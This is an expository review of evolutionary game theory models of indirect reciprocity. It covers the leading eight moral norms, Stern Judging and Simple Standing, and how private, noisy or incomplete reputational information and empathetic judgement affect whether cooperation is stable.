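# Indirect reciprocity under private, noisy and incomplete reputational information

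## Reputation-based cooperation and what changes when opinions are private

Indirect reciprocity is a way for cooperation to survive among people who may never meet twice. When someone helps, a third party who knows their record later returns the help, whereas in direct reciprocity the recipient does. Evolutionary game theorists study this with model populations in which each member follows a rule of behaviour, and rules with higher payoffs spread, usually by imitation. They want to know which ways of judging others let helpers prosper and stop those who never help from taking over.

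Many of these models assume that everyone in a population shares the same opinion of each member, while others let opinions differ from person to person. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, point out that the two kinds of model often contradict each other. For example, a strict norm called Stern Judging does very well when everyone agrees but badly in most models where people may disagree.

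### The donation game

Both families start from the donation game, in which two players are chosen at random, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b greater than c. Giving is cooperation and refusing is defection. Other members of the population may watch as observers. Everyone would be better off if all donors gave than if all refused, but a donor in a single anonymous game only loses by giving.

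Reputation can reverse that. Suppose a player who always defects (ALLD) enters a population of discriminators, who help only recipients they consider good. Let p be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and suppose donors treat unknown recipients as good. Over one turn in each role, a discriminator among other discriminators gains b and loses c. The defector loses nothing but gains b only from donors who do not know its record, for an average of (1 − p)b. The discriminator earns more when b − c > (1 − p)b, or p > c/b. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, traces this condition to the first models of 1998. If the benefit is five times the cost, donors need to know the recipient's record more than a fifth of the time.

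The calculation leaves out mistakes, and it leaves out the question of what a record should contain.

### Judging a donor who refuses

Suppose Ben has a bad reputation because he refused to help someone with a good one. Ann then has the chance to help Ben and refuses. How should an observer judge Ann?

An observer with a first-order assessment rule looks only at the action. Under the first-order rule called Scoring, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the recipient is, so Ann is bad because she refused Ben. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, so the observer can distinguish refusing Ben, who has a bad reputation, from refusing someone who deserves help. A third-order rule also takes Ann's own reputation into account. Under some third-order norms, a good donor who refuses Ben stays good, while a bad donor who refuses him stays bad.

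Discriminators limit defection by refusing to help defectors, but under Scoring each refusal gives the discriminator a bad reputation. The next discriminator to meet that donor will refuse to help and become bad in turn. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden had proposed a remedy based on what he called standing, in which a refusal counts against the donor only if the recipient was good.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives when a donor should help in a population that shares all its opinions. Helping is worthwhile if the resulting increase in the donor's chance of a good label, multiplied by the long-run value of that label, exceeds c. Among discriminators with a first- or second-order norm, this value is exactly b, because the label lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and the player is a recipient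 once on average before then.

Let e₂ be the probability that the population assigns the wrong label. Helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good label from e₂ to 1 − e₂, so helping is worthwhile when (1 − 2e₂)b > c. With b = 5, c = 1 and a 5% error rate, the left side is 4.5, well above c. Under Scoring, the same condition applies to helping a bad recipient such as Ben, so a player who always helps (ALLC) does better than a discriminator. Under a standing rule that labels donors good for any action towards a bad recipient, Ann gains nothing by helping Ben and does best to refuse.

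Their equations also give the share of players in good standing. If everyone is a discriminator, that share settles at 1 − e₂ under the standing rule. Under Scoring it settles at one half, however rare the errors are, because every bad label leads to a refusal, which normally produces another bad label. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) had also concluded, in *A tale of two defectors*, that once errors enter the model, Scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity but a standing strategy can.

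Real people may be less discerning than this argument requires. Sigmund notes that many participants in experiments seem content with first-order judgement, possibly because anything more is mentally taxing. Buyers' ratings on eBay were also first-order, since they didn't take the buyer's reputation into account.

### The leading eight

A third-order assessment rule assigns a label in each of eight situations, in which a good or bad donor helps or refuses a good or bad recipient, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. An action rule covers four situations, since the donor and the recipient may each be good or bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations and found that only eight assessment rules could keep cooperation at a high level. In *The leading eight* (2006), they then analysed what made those eight work.

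The table gives each of the eight norms with its action rule. G and B are the good and bad labels a donor can receive, and C and D stand for cooperating and defecting. The last two columns show two norms outside the eight, Scoring and Shunning, both with the discriminator's action rule. Under Shunning, only helping a good recipient makes a donor good.

| Situation | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 | L8 | Scoring | Shunning |
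|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor helps good recipient | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G |
| Good donor helps bad recipient | G | B | G | G | B | B | G | B | G | B |
| Bad donor helps good recipient | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G |
| Bad donor helps bad recipient | G | G | G | B | G | B | B | B | G | B |
| Good donor refuses good recipient | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
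| Good donor refuses bad recipient | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | B | B |
| Bad donor refuses good recipient | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| Bad donor refuses bad recipient | B | B | G | G | G | G | B | B | B | B |
| Action: good donor, good recipient | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Action: good donor, bad recipient | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Action: bad donor, good recipient | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
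| Action: bad donor, bad recipient | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Five of the eight assessment rows are the same for all of L1 to L8. Helping a good recipient always earns a good label, so a bad donor can become good again. Refusing a good recipient always earns a bad label. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, which resolves Ann's case. Scoring and Shunning would both label that donor bad.

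The other three rows all concern bad recipients. Each can assign either a good or a bad label, which gives eight norms. The labels determine the action rule, because a donor should help only where helping leads to a better label than refusing. When two bad players meet, this is true only under L1 and L2, so only those two norms prescribe help.

L3, Simple Standing, is the rule used in the algebra above, under which only refusing a good recipient makes a donor bad. Under L6, Stern Judging, donors are good if they help good recipients and refuse bad ones, and bad otherwise. These two are the only second-order norms among the eight. Both give a good label to a bad player who refuses another bad player, which Sigmund finds rather odd. L2, Consistent Standing, and L6 each leave exactly one reputation-preserving action in every situation. When both players are bad, that action is to help under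 L2 and to refuse under L6. L7, Staying, leaves the donor's label unchanged whenever the recipient is bad.

Shunning can be stable without sustaining a high level of cooperation. No action towards a bad recipient can earn a donor a good label, so refusing is the best reply. When opinions are shared and (1 − 2e₂)b > c, neither ALLC nor ALLD does better than a discriminator. But a discriminator who meets a bad recipient becomes bad, just as under Scoring, and the share of good players again settles at one half. In simulations with shared opinions, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017, *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*) found a cooperation rate of about 56% under Shunning, compared with 94% under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

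The leading eight are evolutionarily stable in the sense that once everyone uses one of them, a small minority with a different action rule, such as ALLC or ALLD, earns less. Sigmund stresses that this result does not cover a minority with a different assessment rule. These models cannot really address that case because they assume that everyone shares the same assessment of each player.

### One verdict for everybody

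The whole result depends on that single assessment. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's model, one observer watches each interaction and passes on a verdict that the entire population adopts, so not everyone has to see every interaction. This is called public assessment, and modellers usually justify it by pointing to gossip.

They did allow for mistakes, both in carrying out intended help and in reporting what happened. But because everyone shares the same verdict, everyone also shares any mistake in it. Suppose Ann helps Ben, whom everyone considers good, and the observer wrongly reports a refusal. Everyone now wrongly considers Ann bad. When Cara meets Ann next and refuses to help her, everyone regards the refusal as justified, and Cara keeps her good reputation. Ann regains hers the next time she helps a good recipient and the observer reports it correctly. The mistake harms Ann for a while but doesn't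 damage anyone else's reputation.

Sigmund gives two reasons for dropping the assumption that reputations are public. First, it is unrealistic to suppose that everyone hears about every interaction. Second, a model of competition between two assessment rules has to let their followers disagree, because a strict observer and a lenient one will label the same donor differently.

### Private opinions and the image matrix

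Under private assessment each player keeps an individual list of opinions. Putting the lists together gives the image matrix, a table recording who considers whom good. Each row belongs to the person judging and each column to the person judged. Here is one for three players, with the same pattern of opinions as an example in Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*:

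| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's opinion of | good | good | good |
| Ben's opinion of | good | good | good |
| Cara's opinion of | good | bad | good |

Cara thinks badly of Ben, but the other two do not. This could not happen with public assessment, where all the entries in a column would be the same and a single row would describe the whole population. Private opinions make the mathematics much harder because they allow many more states. Three players can be in 2³ = 8 states with shared opinions and 2⁹ = 512 with private ones. For 50 players with private opinions, the number is 2²⁵⁰⁰. This is why much of the work on private assessment relies on simulation. *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021), a thesis that includes the 2018 study, describes runs of a million rounds or more to estimate what each player earns.

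Disagreement can enter the matrix in three ways, even when everyone follows the same norm.

One source of disagreement is an earlier difference of opinion. Suppose that Ann helps Ben in the table above, under Stern Judging, and all three see it correctly. Ben considers himself good, so he keeps his good opinion of Ann. Cara considers Ben bad, so she now considers Ann bad too. Nobody has made an error in this round, yet the disagreement about Ben has led to one about Ann. Under Simple Standing, Cara would have kept her good opinion of Ann, because helping a bad recipient is acceptable under that norm. But if Cara is the donor and refuses to help Ben, she thinks her refusal is justified, while Ann and Ben see her refuse someone good and now consider her bad under every one of the leading eight norms.

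Missed interactions are another source of disagreement. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, the donor and the recipient always learn what the donor did, while each third party learns it with probability q. Anyone who misses it keeps their old opinion of the donor. So if a good donor refuses to help a good recipient and Cara doesn't see it, she still thinks the donor is good when the others think the donor is bad. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) treats this kind of incomplete observation as a distinct form of missing information. Cara has an outdated opinion, whereas the donor in the c/b calculation knew nothing about the recipient.

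The remaining source of disagreement is error by observers, as distinct from error by donors. An execution error, which occurs with probability e₁, makes a donor's intended help fail. This can damage the donor's reputation, but all observers see the same failure, so it does not by itself create disagreement among those who agreed about the recipient. Observer errors occur independently for each observer, with probability e₂. With 50 observers and an error rate of 5%, the chance that all of them get a given interaction right is about 8%.

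Papers model observer errors in two ways. In the model of Hilbe and colleagues, an observer mistakes help for refusal or refusal for help. In Murase and Hilbe's model, the observer assigns the opposite of the label that the norm prescribes. The difference matters for lenient norms such as Simple Standing, which labels a donor good for either helping or refusing a bad recipient. An observer who misreads the donor's action toward a bad recipient therefore still assigns the right label, while an error in the label itself makes the label wrong whoever the recipient was.

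### Who watches which interaction

Modellers of private assessment also have to decide how many players judge the same interaction. With simultaneous observation, several players may see one interaction and update their opinions of the donor. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), all observers update at once, each using their own opinion of the recipient. With solitary observation, one randomly chosen player judges each interaction, so two players' opinions of the same donor are based on different actions.

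The choice of observation model determines how well one person's opinion predicts another's. Murase and Hilbe measure this with two quantities: h, the average chance that one player considers another good, and h_G, the chance that Charlie considers Bob good given that Alice does. Under solitary observation, opinions are statistically independent, so h_G equals h. If h is 0.8, two people disagree about a third person 32% of the time. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and they never disagree. Under simultaneous observation, h_G falls between h and 1, because people who witness the same act tend to assign the same label, but errors and earlier disagreements can still make their opinions differ.

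Solitary observation is attractive because independence lets the modeller solve the model exactly by tracking only the number h and ignoring the rest of the matrix. Simultaneous observation becomes solitary observation when q falls to about one observer per interaction. Okada and colleagues ran their main private simulations with 100 players and q = 0.01, or about one observer per interaction. Hilbe and colleagues used 50 players and mostly set q at 0.9, so nearly everyone judged nearly every act.

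## How disagreement breaks the leading eight norms

### How Stern Judging collapses

When opinions are independent, we can use simple algebra to calculate how a few mistakes affect a population. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and judges by Stern Judging. Whether Ann helps Ben or refuses him, Cara considers Ann good if the two of them agree about Ben and bad if they disagree.

Let x be the share of all opinions that are bad. The chance that Ann considers Ben bad and Cara considers him good is x(1 − x), and the reverse is equally likely. Once every player has had a turn as donor, the new share of bad opinions is therefore 2x(1 − x). For small x this is almost 2x, so the share nearly doubles each round. If 1% of opinions are bad at the start and nobody makes a new mistake, the share rises to 2%, 3.9% and 7.5% in the first three rounds and reaches about 50% after eight rounds, where it stays.

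At that point a good label carries no information about whether a player cooperates. A defector refuses everyone, but observers consider half of the recipients bad, so half of the refusals look justified. The defector receives help as often as a Stern Judging player does but never gives any. It earns b/2 per pair of turns, while a Stern Judging player earns (b − c)/2.

In *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, Uchida and Sasaki (2013) proved that the collapse does not require independence. In their model, a fraction q of the population watches each interaction, and each observer may assign the wrong label. The share of good opinions ends at one half unless everyone sees every interaction and no observer errs. They also simulated 100 players with q = 0.99 and an error rate of 1%. After 50 interactions, almost everyone still agreed about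 each player, but after 5,000 the image matrix was in complete disorder.

Errors accumulate under Stern Judging because nothing in the norm corrects a disagreement between observers. Two observers who disagree about one person's reputation will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses to help that person.

Some populations can cooperate even when opinions are private. Followers of Simple Standing and of Scoring can coexist stably with unconditional cooperators, and such a mixture sustains cooperation where Stern Judging fails.

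### Who looks good to whom

Hilbe and colleagues compared all eight norms in simulations. They first held strategies fixed and looked only at reputations. Each population had 30 followers of one norm, 30 ALLC players and 30 ALLD players. Third parties saw 90% of interactions, and anyone who learned of an action misread it 5% of the time. The table shows how often followers of each norm considered other players good, averaged over the second half of two million interactions.

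| Norm | Followers of the same norm | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88.4% | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 56.8% | 63.0% | 10.1% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 89.8% | 96.4% | 30.8% |
| L4 | 87.4% | 95.1% | 30.9% |
| L5 | 65.4% | 70.1% | 42.3% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 50.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| L7 (Staying) | 86.4% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| L8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under Stern Judging, opinions end up random, as the algebra predicts. Under L8, everyone ends up with a bad reputation, because a bad donor can become good only by helping someone the observer considers good. Once no such person is left, no action earns a good label, even if an observer misreads it. L7 can get stuck in the same way, though its followers avoid this if they start with good opinions of each other.

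ALLD players do rather well under L3, L4 and L5. These norms, like L6, give a good label to a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient, so an ALLD player can gain a good label just by meeting another ALLD player.

A subtler problem in the first two columns is that, wherever the norm still distinguishes between people, its followers think better of ALLC players than of each other. Followers sometimes lose reputation by refusing to help someone whom everyone else considers good. ALLC players never refuse on purpose, so they don't lose reputation this way.

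### Recovering from one disagreement

Hilbe and colleagues derived analytically how long a single mistake lasts in a population of N players who all use the same norm. At the start, everyone considers everyone good, except that one player, Cara, considers another, Ben, bad. From then on, everyone sees every interaction and nobody makes another mistake. The population either returns to unanimous good opinions or splits permanently into two hostile groups, with Cara on one side and everyone else on the other.

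Recovery is fast under L1, L3, L4 and L7. Ben considers everyone good, so he helps the next person he meets. Cara sees this and considers him good again. Recovery takes roughly until Ben's next turn as donor, so the time grows in proportion to N. Cara still considers people who help Ben in the meantime good, because all four norms allow a good donor to help a bad recipient.

L2, L5, L6 and L8 do not allow that. Under these norms, if Ann helps Ben, Cara considers Ann bad as well, and may then consider anyone who helps Ann bad too. Recovery takes on the order of N log N interactions in a population of N players. For L6 and L8, Schmid gives the exact average among populations that recover, N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) − N. With 50 players that is about 175 interactions, compared with about 50 under L1 or L3.

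A permanent split cannot happen under L1, L2, L3 or L5. Under L6 and L8 its probability is 1/N, or 2% in a population of 50. Under L4 and L7 it requires such an unlikely series of meetings that its probability is at most 2/(N − 1)!, which is negligible in all but tiny populations.

These results describe a single mistake when nothing else goes wrong. With 50 players all watching and a 5% error rate, each interaction produces 2.5 misreadings on average, so new mistakes arrive long before the population has recovered from the old ones. The effect of these errors then depends on whether each mistake spreads while it lasts. Under L1 and L3 it mostly doesn't, whereas under L2 it spreads for a while before the norm contains it.

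### Competition with ALLC and ALLD

Hilbe and colleagues then let strategies evolve. Each simulation had 50 players and three available strategies: one of the eight norms, ALLC and ALLD. Players tended to imitate those who earned more, and very occasionally one switched to a random strategy. The benefit was five times the cost, and the error and observation rates were the same as before.

Only Consistent Standing (L2) did well, averaging 89.1% of the population over the long run. L1 had 30.0% and L7 24.4%. L3, L4, L5 and L6 each had less than 1%, and nearly everyone defected. L8 had 50%, but its followers consider everyone bad and never help, so they earn the same as ALLD players and the population drifts between the two.

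Under L1 and L7, the population cycles between strategies. ALLC players have better reputations than the norm's followers and replace them, ALLD players then exploit and replace the ALLC players, and eventually the norm's followers return. The population spends about two thirds of its time at ALLD because that is the hardest stage to leave.

Under L3 to L6, a population of defectors hardly ever escapes defection. For example, a single Simple Standing player among 49 defectors judges a defector good after it refuses to help a bad recipient and bad after it refuses to help a good one, so about half of the defectors look good to the player at any time. The player gives up payoff to help them and gets nothing back. Under L1 or L7, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays bad, so a lone player soon stops helping most defectors and loses little before others with the same norm appear.

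L2 labels defectors correctly in this situation. It also has a defence against ALLC, because a good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes bad. But the same judgement turns a disagreement about a recipient into a disagreement about the donor, so L2 players often refuse to help each other. Even when everyone uses L2 and sees every interaction, cooperation falls below 70% once the error rate passes 5%. In the evolutionary simulations, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%, whatever the benefit, error rate or observation probability.

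The 89.1% also comes from a contest with only two rivals, ALLC and ALLD. With c = 1, a single ALLD player can invade an L2 population when b is below about 1.5, and a single ALLC player can when b is above about 5. Schmid shows that between these values L2 can be invaded by another mutant, which differs from it only in judging a good donor bad for refusing to help a bad recipient.

More frequent random switching between strategies helps somewhat. Cooperation was highest when players switched at random in 1% to 10% of updates, because L1 and L7 could then coexist with ALLC for long periods. These mixtures were still vulnerable to ALLD.

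### Can Simple Standing be stable after all?

Simple Standing almost disappeared in those simulations, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) showed mathematically that it can be stable in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. They studied a large population in which everyone watches every interaction and each observer assigns the wrong label with probability e₂. They tested each of the 16 possible second-order norms against rare followers of the other 15, with everyone acting as a discriminator.

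At an error rate of 10%, Simple Standing resists invasion by all 15 other norms when b/c is 3. When b/c is 1.1, Scoring can invade, and when it is 20, a norm that calls everyone good can. The stable range widens as errors become rarer, and the cooperation rate is close to 1 − 2e₂. Stern Judging is not stable at any error rate or benefit. Simple Standing can be stable because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree about a donor who helps.

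*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) extended the method to all of the leading eight, with ALLC and ALLD as the only invaders. A norm's performance depends largely on how it judges a good donor who helps a bad recipient, and how it judges a bad donor who does the same. L1, L3, L4 and L7 approve of the good donor, and they achieve nearly full cooperation when errors are rare. L2 and L5 condemn the good donor but approve of the bad one. Their cooperation rate is about 80% at low error rates, and they resist invasion over a wider range of b/c. L6 and L8 condemn both donors, and their cooperation rate does not exceed one half. ALLD always invades L6, and it invades L8 unless b/c is above roughly 5 to 10.

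If execution never fails and observer errors are rare, L1, L3, L4 and L7 resist both invaders only in the narrow range where b/c is between 1 and 2. The upper limit comes from ALLC's better reputation. A share 1 − 2e₂ of others consider a follower of the norm good. Observers' errors about the follower account for one e₂, and refusals caused by the follower's own errors account for the other. An ALLC player never refuses, so a share 1 − e₂ consider it good. The follower earns (1 − 2e₂)(b − c) and the ALLC player earns (1 − e₂)b − c, so the follower does better only if b < 2c.

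Simple Standing resisted invasion at b/c = 3 in the other analysis because the mutant there was a less dangerous invader than ALLC, which helps without looking at reputations. That mutant calls everyone good, but it makes labelling errors like everyone else, so it sometimes considers a good person bad, refuses to help and loses reputation. To first order in e₂, its reputation is no better than a Simple Standing player's, and it gives up more payoff by helping.

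This largely reconciles the analysis with the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. The simulations set the benefit at five times the cost, well above the limit of two, so ALLC should be able to invade Simple Standing. The two approaches also measure different things. A stability analysis starts with a population that already follows the norm and tests whether a few mutants can spread. In the simulations, the norm must also spread again whenever defectors take over, and this is where Simple Standing does so badly. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflicting results to the difference between stability in a deterministic model and the chance of takeover in a random one.

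Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, allowed far more invaders by testing 258 strategies against one another. The strategies covered all assessment rules up to third order, and the population was infinitely large, with only a few observers per interaction. Without errors, 15 cooperative strategies were stable against every other strategy for at least some values of b/c, whatever the initial opinions. All 15, including Simple Standing, approved of a good donor who helps, whoever the recipient is. With errors, only ALLD remained stable.

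The small number of observers matters as much as the long list of invaders, because it makes opinions nearly independent. Ann can't use her own opinion of Ben to predict what observers think of him, so helping him has the same effect on her reputation whether she considers him good or bad. She should therefore help everyone if that effect is worth the cost and no one if it isn't, which leaves her no reason to discriminate. Without errors the problem does not arise, because the cooperative populations settle into unanimous good opinions.

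Perret and colleagues count any advantage as a successful invasion. They point out that when selection is weak and partly random, a cooperative strategy could remain common without being stable in this strict sense. Their result therefore allows for some cooperation in a noisy population, but not for a norm that reliably keeps out every rival.

### Missing information without disagreement

Most of these models combine private opinions, errors and missed interactions, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes cooperation to fail. Missed interactions aren't necessary, because Uchida and Sasaki proved that any rate of observer error is enough to ruin Stern Judging even when everyone sees every interaction. Hilbe and colleagues varied the observation probability between 10% and 90% and found that five of the eight norms never supported much cooperation. For the other three, L1, L2 and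 L7, cooperation typically stayed below 70%.

Kim and Murase isolated the effect of missing information by keeping assessment public. In their first model, the population sees a donor's action with probability q and otherwise leaves the donor's reputation unchanged, so nobody disagrees. Lowering q does not change which norms are stable, because it has two effects that cancel exactly. If the population sees only a quarter of actions, a label lasts four times as long and is worth four times as much, but each action is only a quarter as likely to change it. This result requires players to stay in the population long enough, since someone with a bad label may otherwise have too few chances to lose it.

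In their second model, the donor and observers either all identify the recipient's reputation, with probability q_f, or all fail to and treat the recipient as unknown. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) had already studied this case in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*. Stable cooperation requires q_f × b > c, the same c/b condition as in the early models. Opinions are still shared, but a good reputation is worth less because it often doesn't affect how donors behave.

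Under private assessment, missed interactions also create disagreement. Uchida and Sasaki found that, even without observer errors, missed interactions reduce the share of good opinions under Stern Judging to one half. Kim and Murase therefore warn that their cancellation result does not carry over to private opinions. Once q is so low that opinions are independent, no norm can keep cooperation stable in a population where everyone follows it.

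*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that missed interactions do less harm. Its model replaces the good and bad labels with a continuous scale. Even though assessment is private, lowering q mainly changes how opinions converge and doesn't alter the overall conclusions. But the analysis considers only mutants whose behaviour is close to that of the population, so it doesn't cover the sudden arrival of an ALLD player.

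## Judging from the donor's point of view, and other changes to private judgement

Under Stern Judging, Cara condemns Ann whenever Ann acts on an opinion of Ben that Cara doesn't share, even if Ann followed the norm. In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) asked what would happen if Cara judged Ann by Ann's opinion of Ben instead of Cara's own.

### Whose opinion of the recipient counts

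Suppose Ann considers Ben bad and refuses to help him, while Cara considers Ben good. Under egocentric evaluation, Cara relies on her own opinion of Ben, so she sees Ann refuse a good recipient and labels Ann bad. Under empathetic evaluation, Cara uses Ann's opinion of Ben instead. Stern Judging approves of refusing a bad recipient, so Cara labels Ann good. Cara and Ann still disagree about Ben, but their disagreement no longer makes Cara consider Ann bad.

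Empathy in this sense differs from leniency. If Ann refuses to help Ben although she considers him good, an empathetic Cara condemns her, even if Cara herself thinks Ben deserved the refusal.

The parameter E is the probability that an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient. At E = 0, all judgement is egocentric, as in the private models of Hilbe and colleagues and of Okada and colleagues. At E = 1, all judgement is empathetic, and the equations match those for public assessment. People may still disagree about Ben, but this does not affect how they judge Ann.

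### How much empathy Stern Judging needs

Consider a population of discriminators who all use Stern Judging, and let g be the share of opinions that are good. Let a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, where e₂ is the probability that an observer assigns the wrong label. This is the chance that a donor who means to help receives the label that help deserves. Either nothing goes wrong, or the help fails and the observer's own error cancels the failure. Radzvilavicius and colleagues show that g settles where

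g = E[ga + (1 − g)(1 − e₂)] + (1 − E)[g²a + g(1 − g)(e₂ + 1 − a) + (1 − g)²(1 − e₂)].

The first bracket covers empathetic observers. The donor considers the recipient good with probability g, and then tries to help and gets a good label with probability a. A donor who considers the recipient bad refuses, and gets a good label unless the observer errs.

The second bracket covers egocentric observers, whose own opinion of the recipient also matters. If the donor and observer agree about the recipient, the result is the same as before. The middle term covers the two ways they can disagree, each with probability g(1 − g). In both cases, the donor gets a good label only through an error.

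The table shows this for e₁ = e₂ = 0.02. It also shows how discriminators judge a rare ALLD player, and how large b/c must be for that player to earn less than they do.

| E | Good opinions of discriminators | Good opinions of a rare ALLD player | b/c needed to keep ALLD out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | no value is enough |
| 0.25 | 64% | 36% | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 18% | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 93% | 8% | 1.10 |
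| 1 | 96% | 6% | 1.06 |

Most of the improvement comes before E reaches 0.75. Without errors, the share x of bad opinions becomes 2(1 − E)x(1 − x) each round, so it shrinks when E is above one half.

Under Simple Standing, disagreement about a recipient harms a donor's reputation only if the donor refuses to help. When everyone is a discriminator and judges egocentrically, without any empathy, the equation for the share of good opinions is exactly the same as under Stern Judging with E = 0.5, so 83% of opinions are good.

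Empathetic Stern Judging also prevents ALLC from invading. ALLC's better reputation undermined several norms in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. ALLC players help people they themselves consider bad, and empathetic observers judge them bad for it. At E = 1, about 93% of opinions of a rare ALLC player are good, compared with 96% for discriminators.

### Which norm sustains the most cooperation

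Radzvilavicius and colleagues then let ALLC, ALLD and discriminators compete while E stayed fixed. In an infinite population, each norm leads either to universal defection or to a state with some cooperation, depending on the starting mix. More empathy widens the range of starting mixes that lead to cooperation under Stern Judging, Simple Standing and Shunning. At E = 1, with b five times c and the same 2% errors, discriminators competing only with ALLD earn more than the defectors once they make up about 21% of the population. E makes no difference under Scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

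They also simulated finite populations of 100 players and averaged cooperation over 150,000 generations in each of 50 replicate runs. In every generation, each player acted as donor towards every other player, and each observer judged each donor on one randomly chosen interaction.

At high empathy (E), Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and then Scoring. This matches the ranking from models with public assessment. Near E = 0, Scoring produced the most and Stern Judging did poorly. Shunning came last throughout. Scoring did not improve as empathy fell, but it moved to the top because Stern Judging and Simple Standing got worse.

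The contrast was smaller when players tried random strategies more often. Stern Judging and Simple Standing then produced less cooperation at high E and more at low E.

### Would empathy evolve?

Even a population that does well with empathetic observers may lose them if observers who ignore other people's perspectives earn more. To test this, Radzvilavicius and colleagues started with a population of discriminators and let E change by small mutations.

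A more empathetic player considers more people good and so helps more often. Because helping lowers the player's own payoff, this is worthwhile only if it improves the player's reputation enough. Under Stern Judging, whether it does depends on how others judge. When everyone else is egocentric and opinions are close to random, helping someone the player considers good does little for the player's reputation. When everyone else is fully empathetic, the player gets a good reputation for refusing to help anyone it considers bad, so it has little reason to think well of people. Empathy is most worthwhile between these extremes, when observers mostly agree but still sometimes judge by their own opinions.

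As a result, Stern Judging has two critical values of empathy (E) when b/c is high enough. With b/c = 5 and 2% errors, they are about 0.27 and 0.73. If E starts above 0.27, it moves to 0.73, where about 93% of opinions are good, but if it starts below 0.27, it falls to zero and ALLD takes over. If b/c is below about 3.4, E declines from any starting point.

Shunning has a single critical value, about 0.19 in the same example. Above it, empathy rises to 1, because refusing never earns a good label under Shunning, so it is always an advantage to find people worth helping. But this brings little cooperation, since only about 34% of opinions are good even at E = 1.

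Under Simple Standing, empathy first moves towards a single intermediate value from any starting point. ALLC players can invade at that value, and as they do, selection favours less and less empathy until it reaches zero. The remaining mixture of discriminators and ALLC players is vulnerable to ALLD, so defection eventually takes over in a finite population.

Empathy can therefore persist under Stern Judging, but the model doesn't explain how it would arise. Selection acts against empathy below the lower critical value, so small mutations cannot carry a fully egocentric population past it.

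### What empathetic judgement takes for granted

The model simply gives empathetic observers the donor's opinion of the recipient. In practice, Cara would have to learn what Ann thought of Ben from something other than Ann's action. If Cara inferred from Ann's refusal that Ann thought Ben was bad, she would by the same reasoning excuse every refusal, including a defector's.

Empathetic judgement could also favour defectors if players did not all share one norm. In this model, ALLD players form opinions by the same norm as everyone else but ignore them, so observers can catch ALLD players refusing to help people those players consider good. Other models define ALLD as a player who considers everyone bad. With 2% errors, fully empathetic observers would label such a player good 98% of the time. The player would receive more help than a discriminator and never give any, so it could invade at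 any value of b/c. Radzvilavicius and colleagues acknowledge that full empathy might favour selfish norms under which players judge everyone bad to avoid helping.

Some models let norms compete. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), groups follow different norms, and Stern Judging tends to displace the others even when its followers start in the minority. Its rivals include Scoring and Simple Standing, but the threat to empathetic observers comes from a norm that condemns everyone.

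Their other main assumption, that each observer sees a different interaction, matters less. It makes opinions independent, and Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. As in the model of Perret and colleagues, a donor does best to help everyone or no one, unless helping and refusing leave the donor equally well off. Observers also cannot tell a resident from a player who helps at random just as often.

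However, that proof applies to observers who judge by their own opinion of the recipient. Empathetic observers judge Ann by her opinion of Ben, so her reputation depends on whom she helps as well as how often. Under Stern Judging with E = 1 and 2% errors, a player who helps at random, but as often as a discriminator does, is good in 89% of opinions, compared with 96% for the discriminator. The equation for g at E = 1 also stays the same if many people watch one interaction, because it doesn't involve the observers' opinions of the recipient.

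### Random forgiveness

A simpler remedy is to forgive some bad behaviour without considering what the donor thought. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, tested two versions of this with the leading eight. With assessment generosity, an observer who would normally label a donor bad sometimes labels the donor good. With action generosity, a donor who would normally refuse to help sometimes helps.

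They first added generosity to the fixed-strategy simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. With 5% assessment generosity, L1 players considered each other bad 12.5% of the time instead of 11.6%, and the share of good opinions about ALLD players rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. Even without errors, assessment generosity led L1 players to consider each other bad 4.1% of the time.

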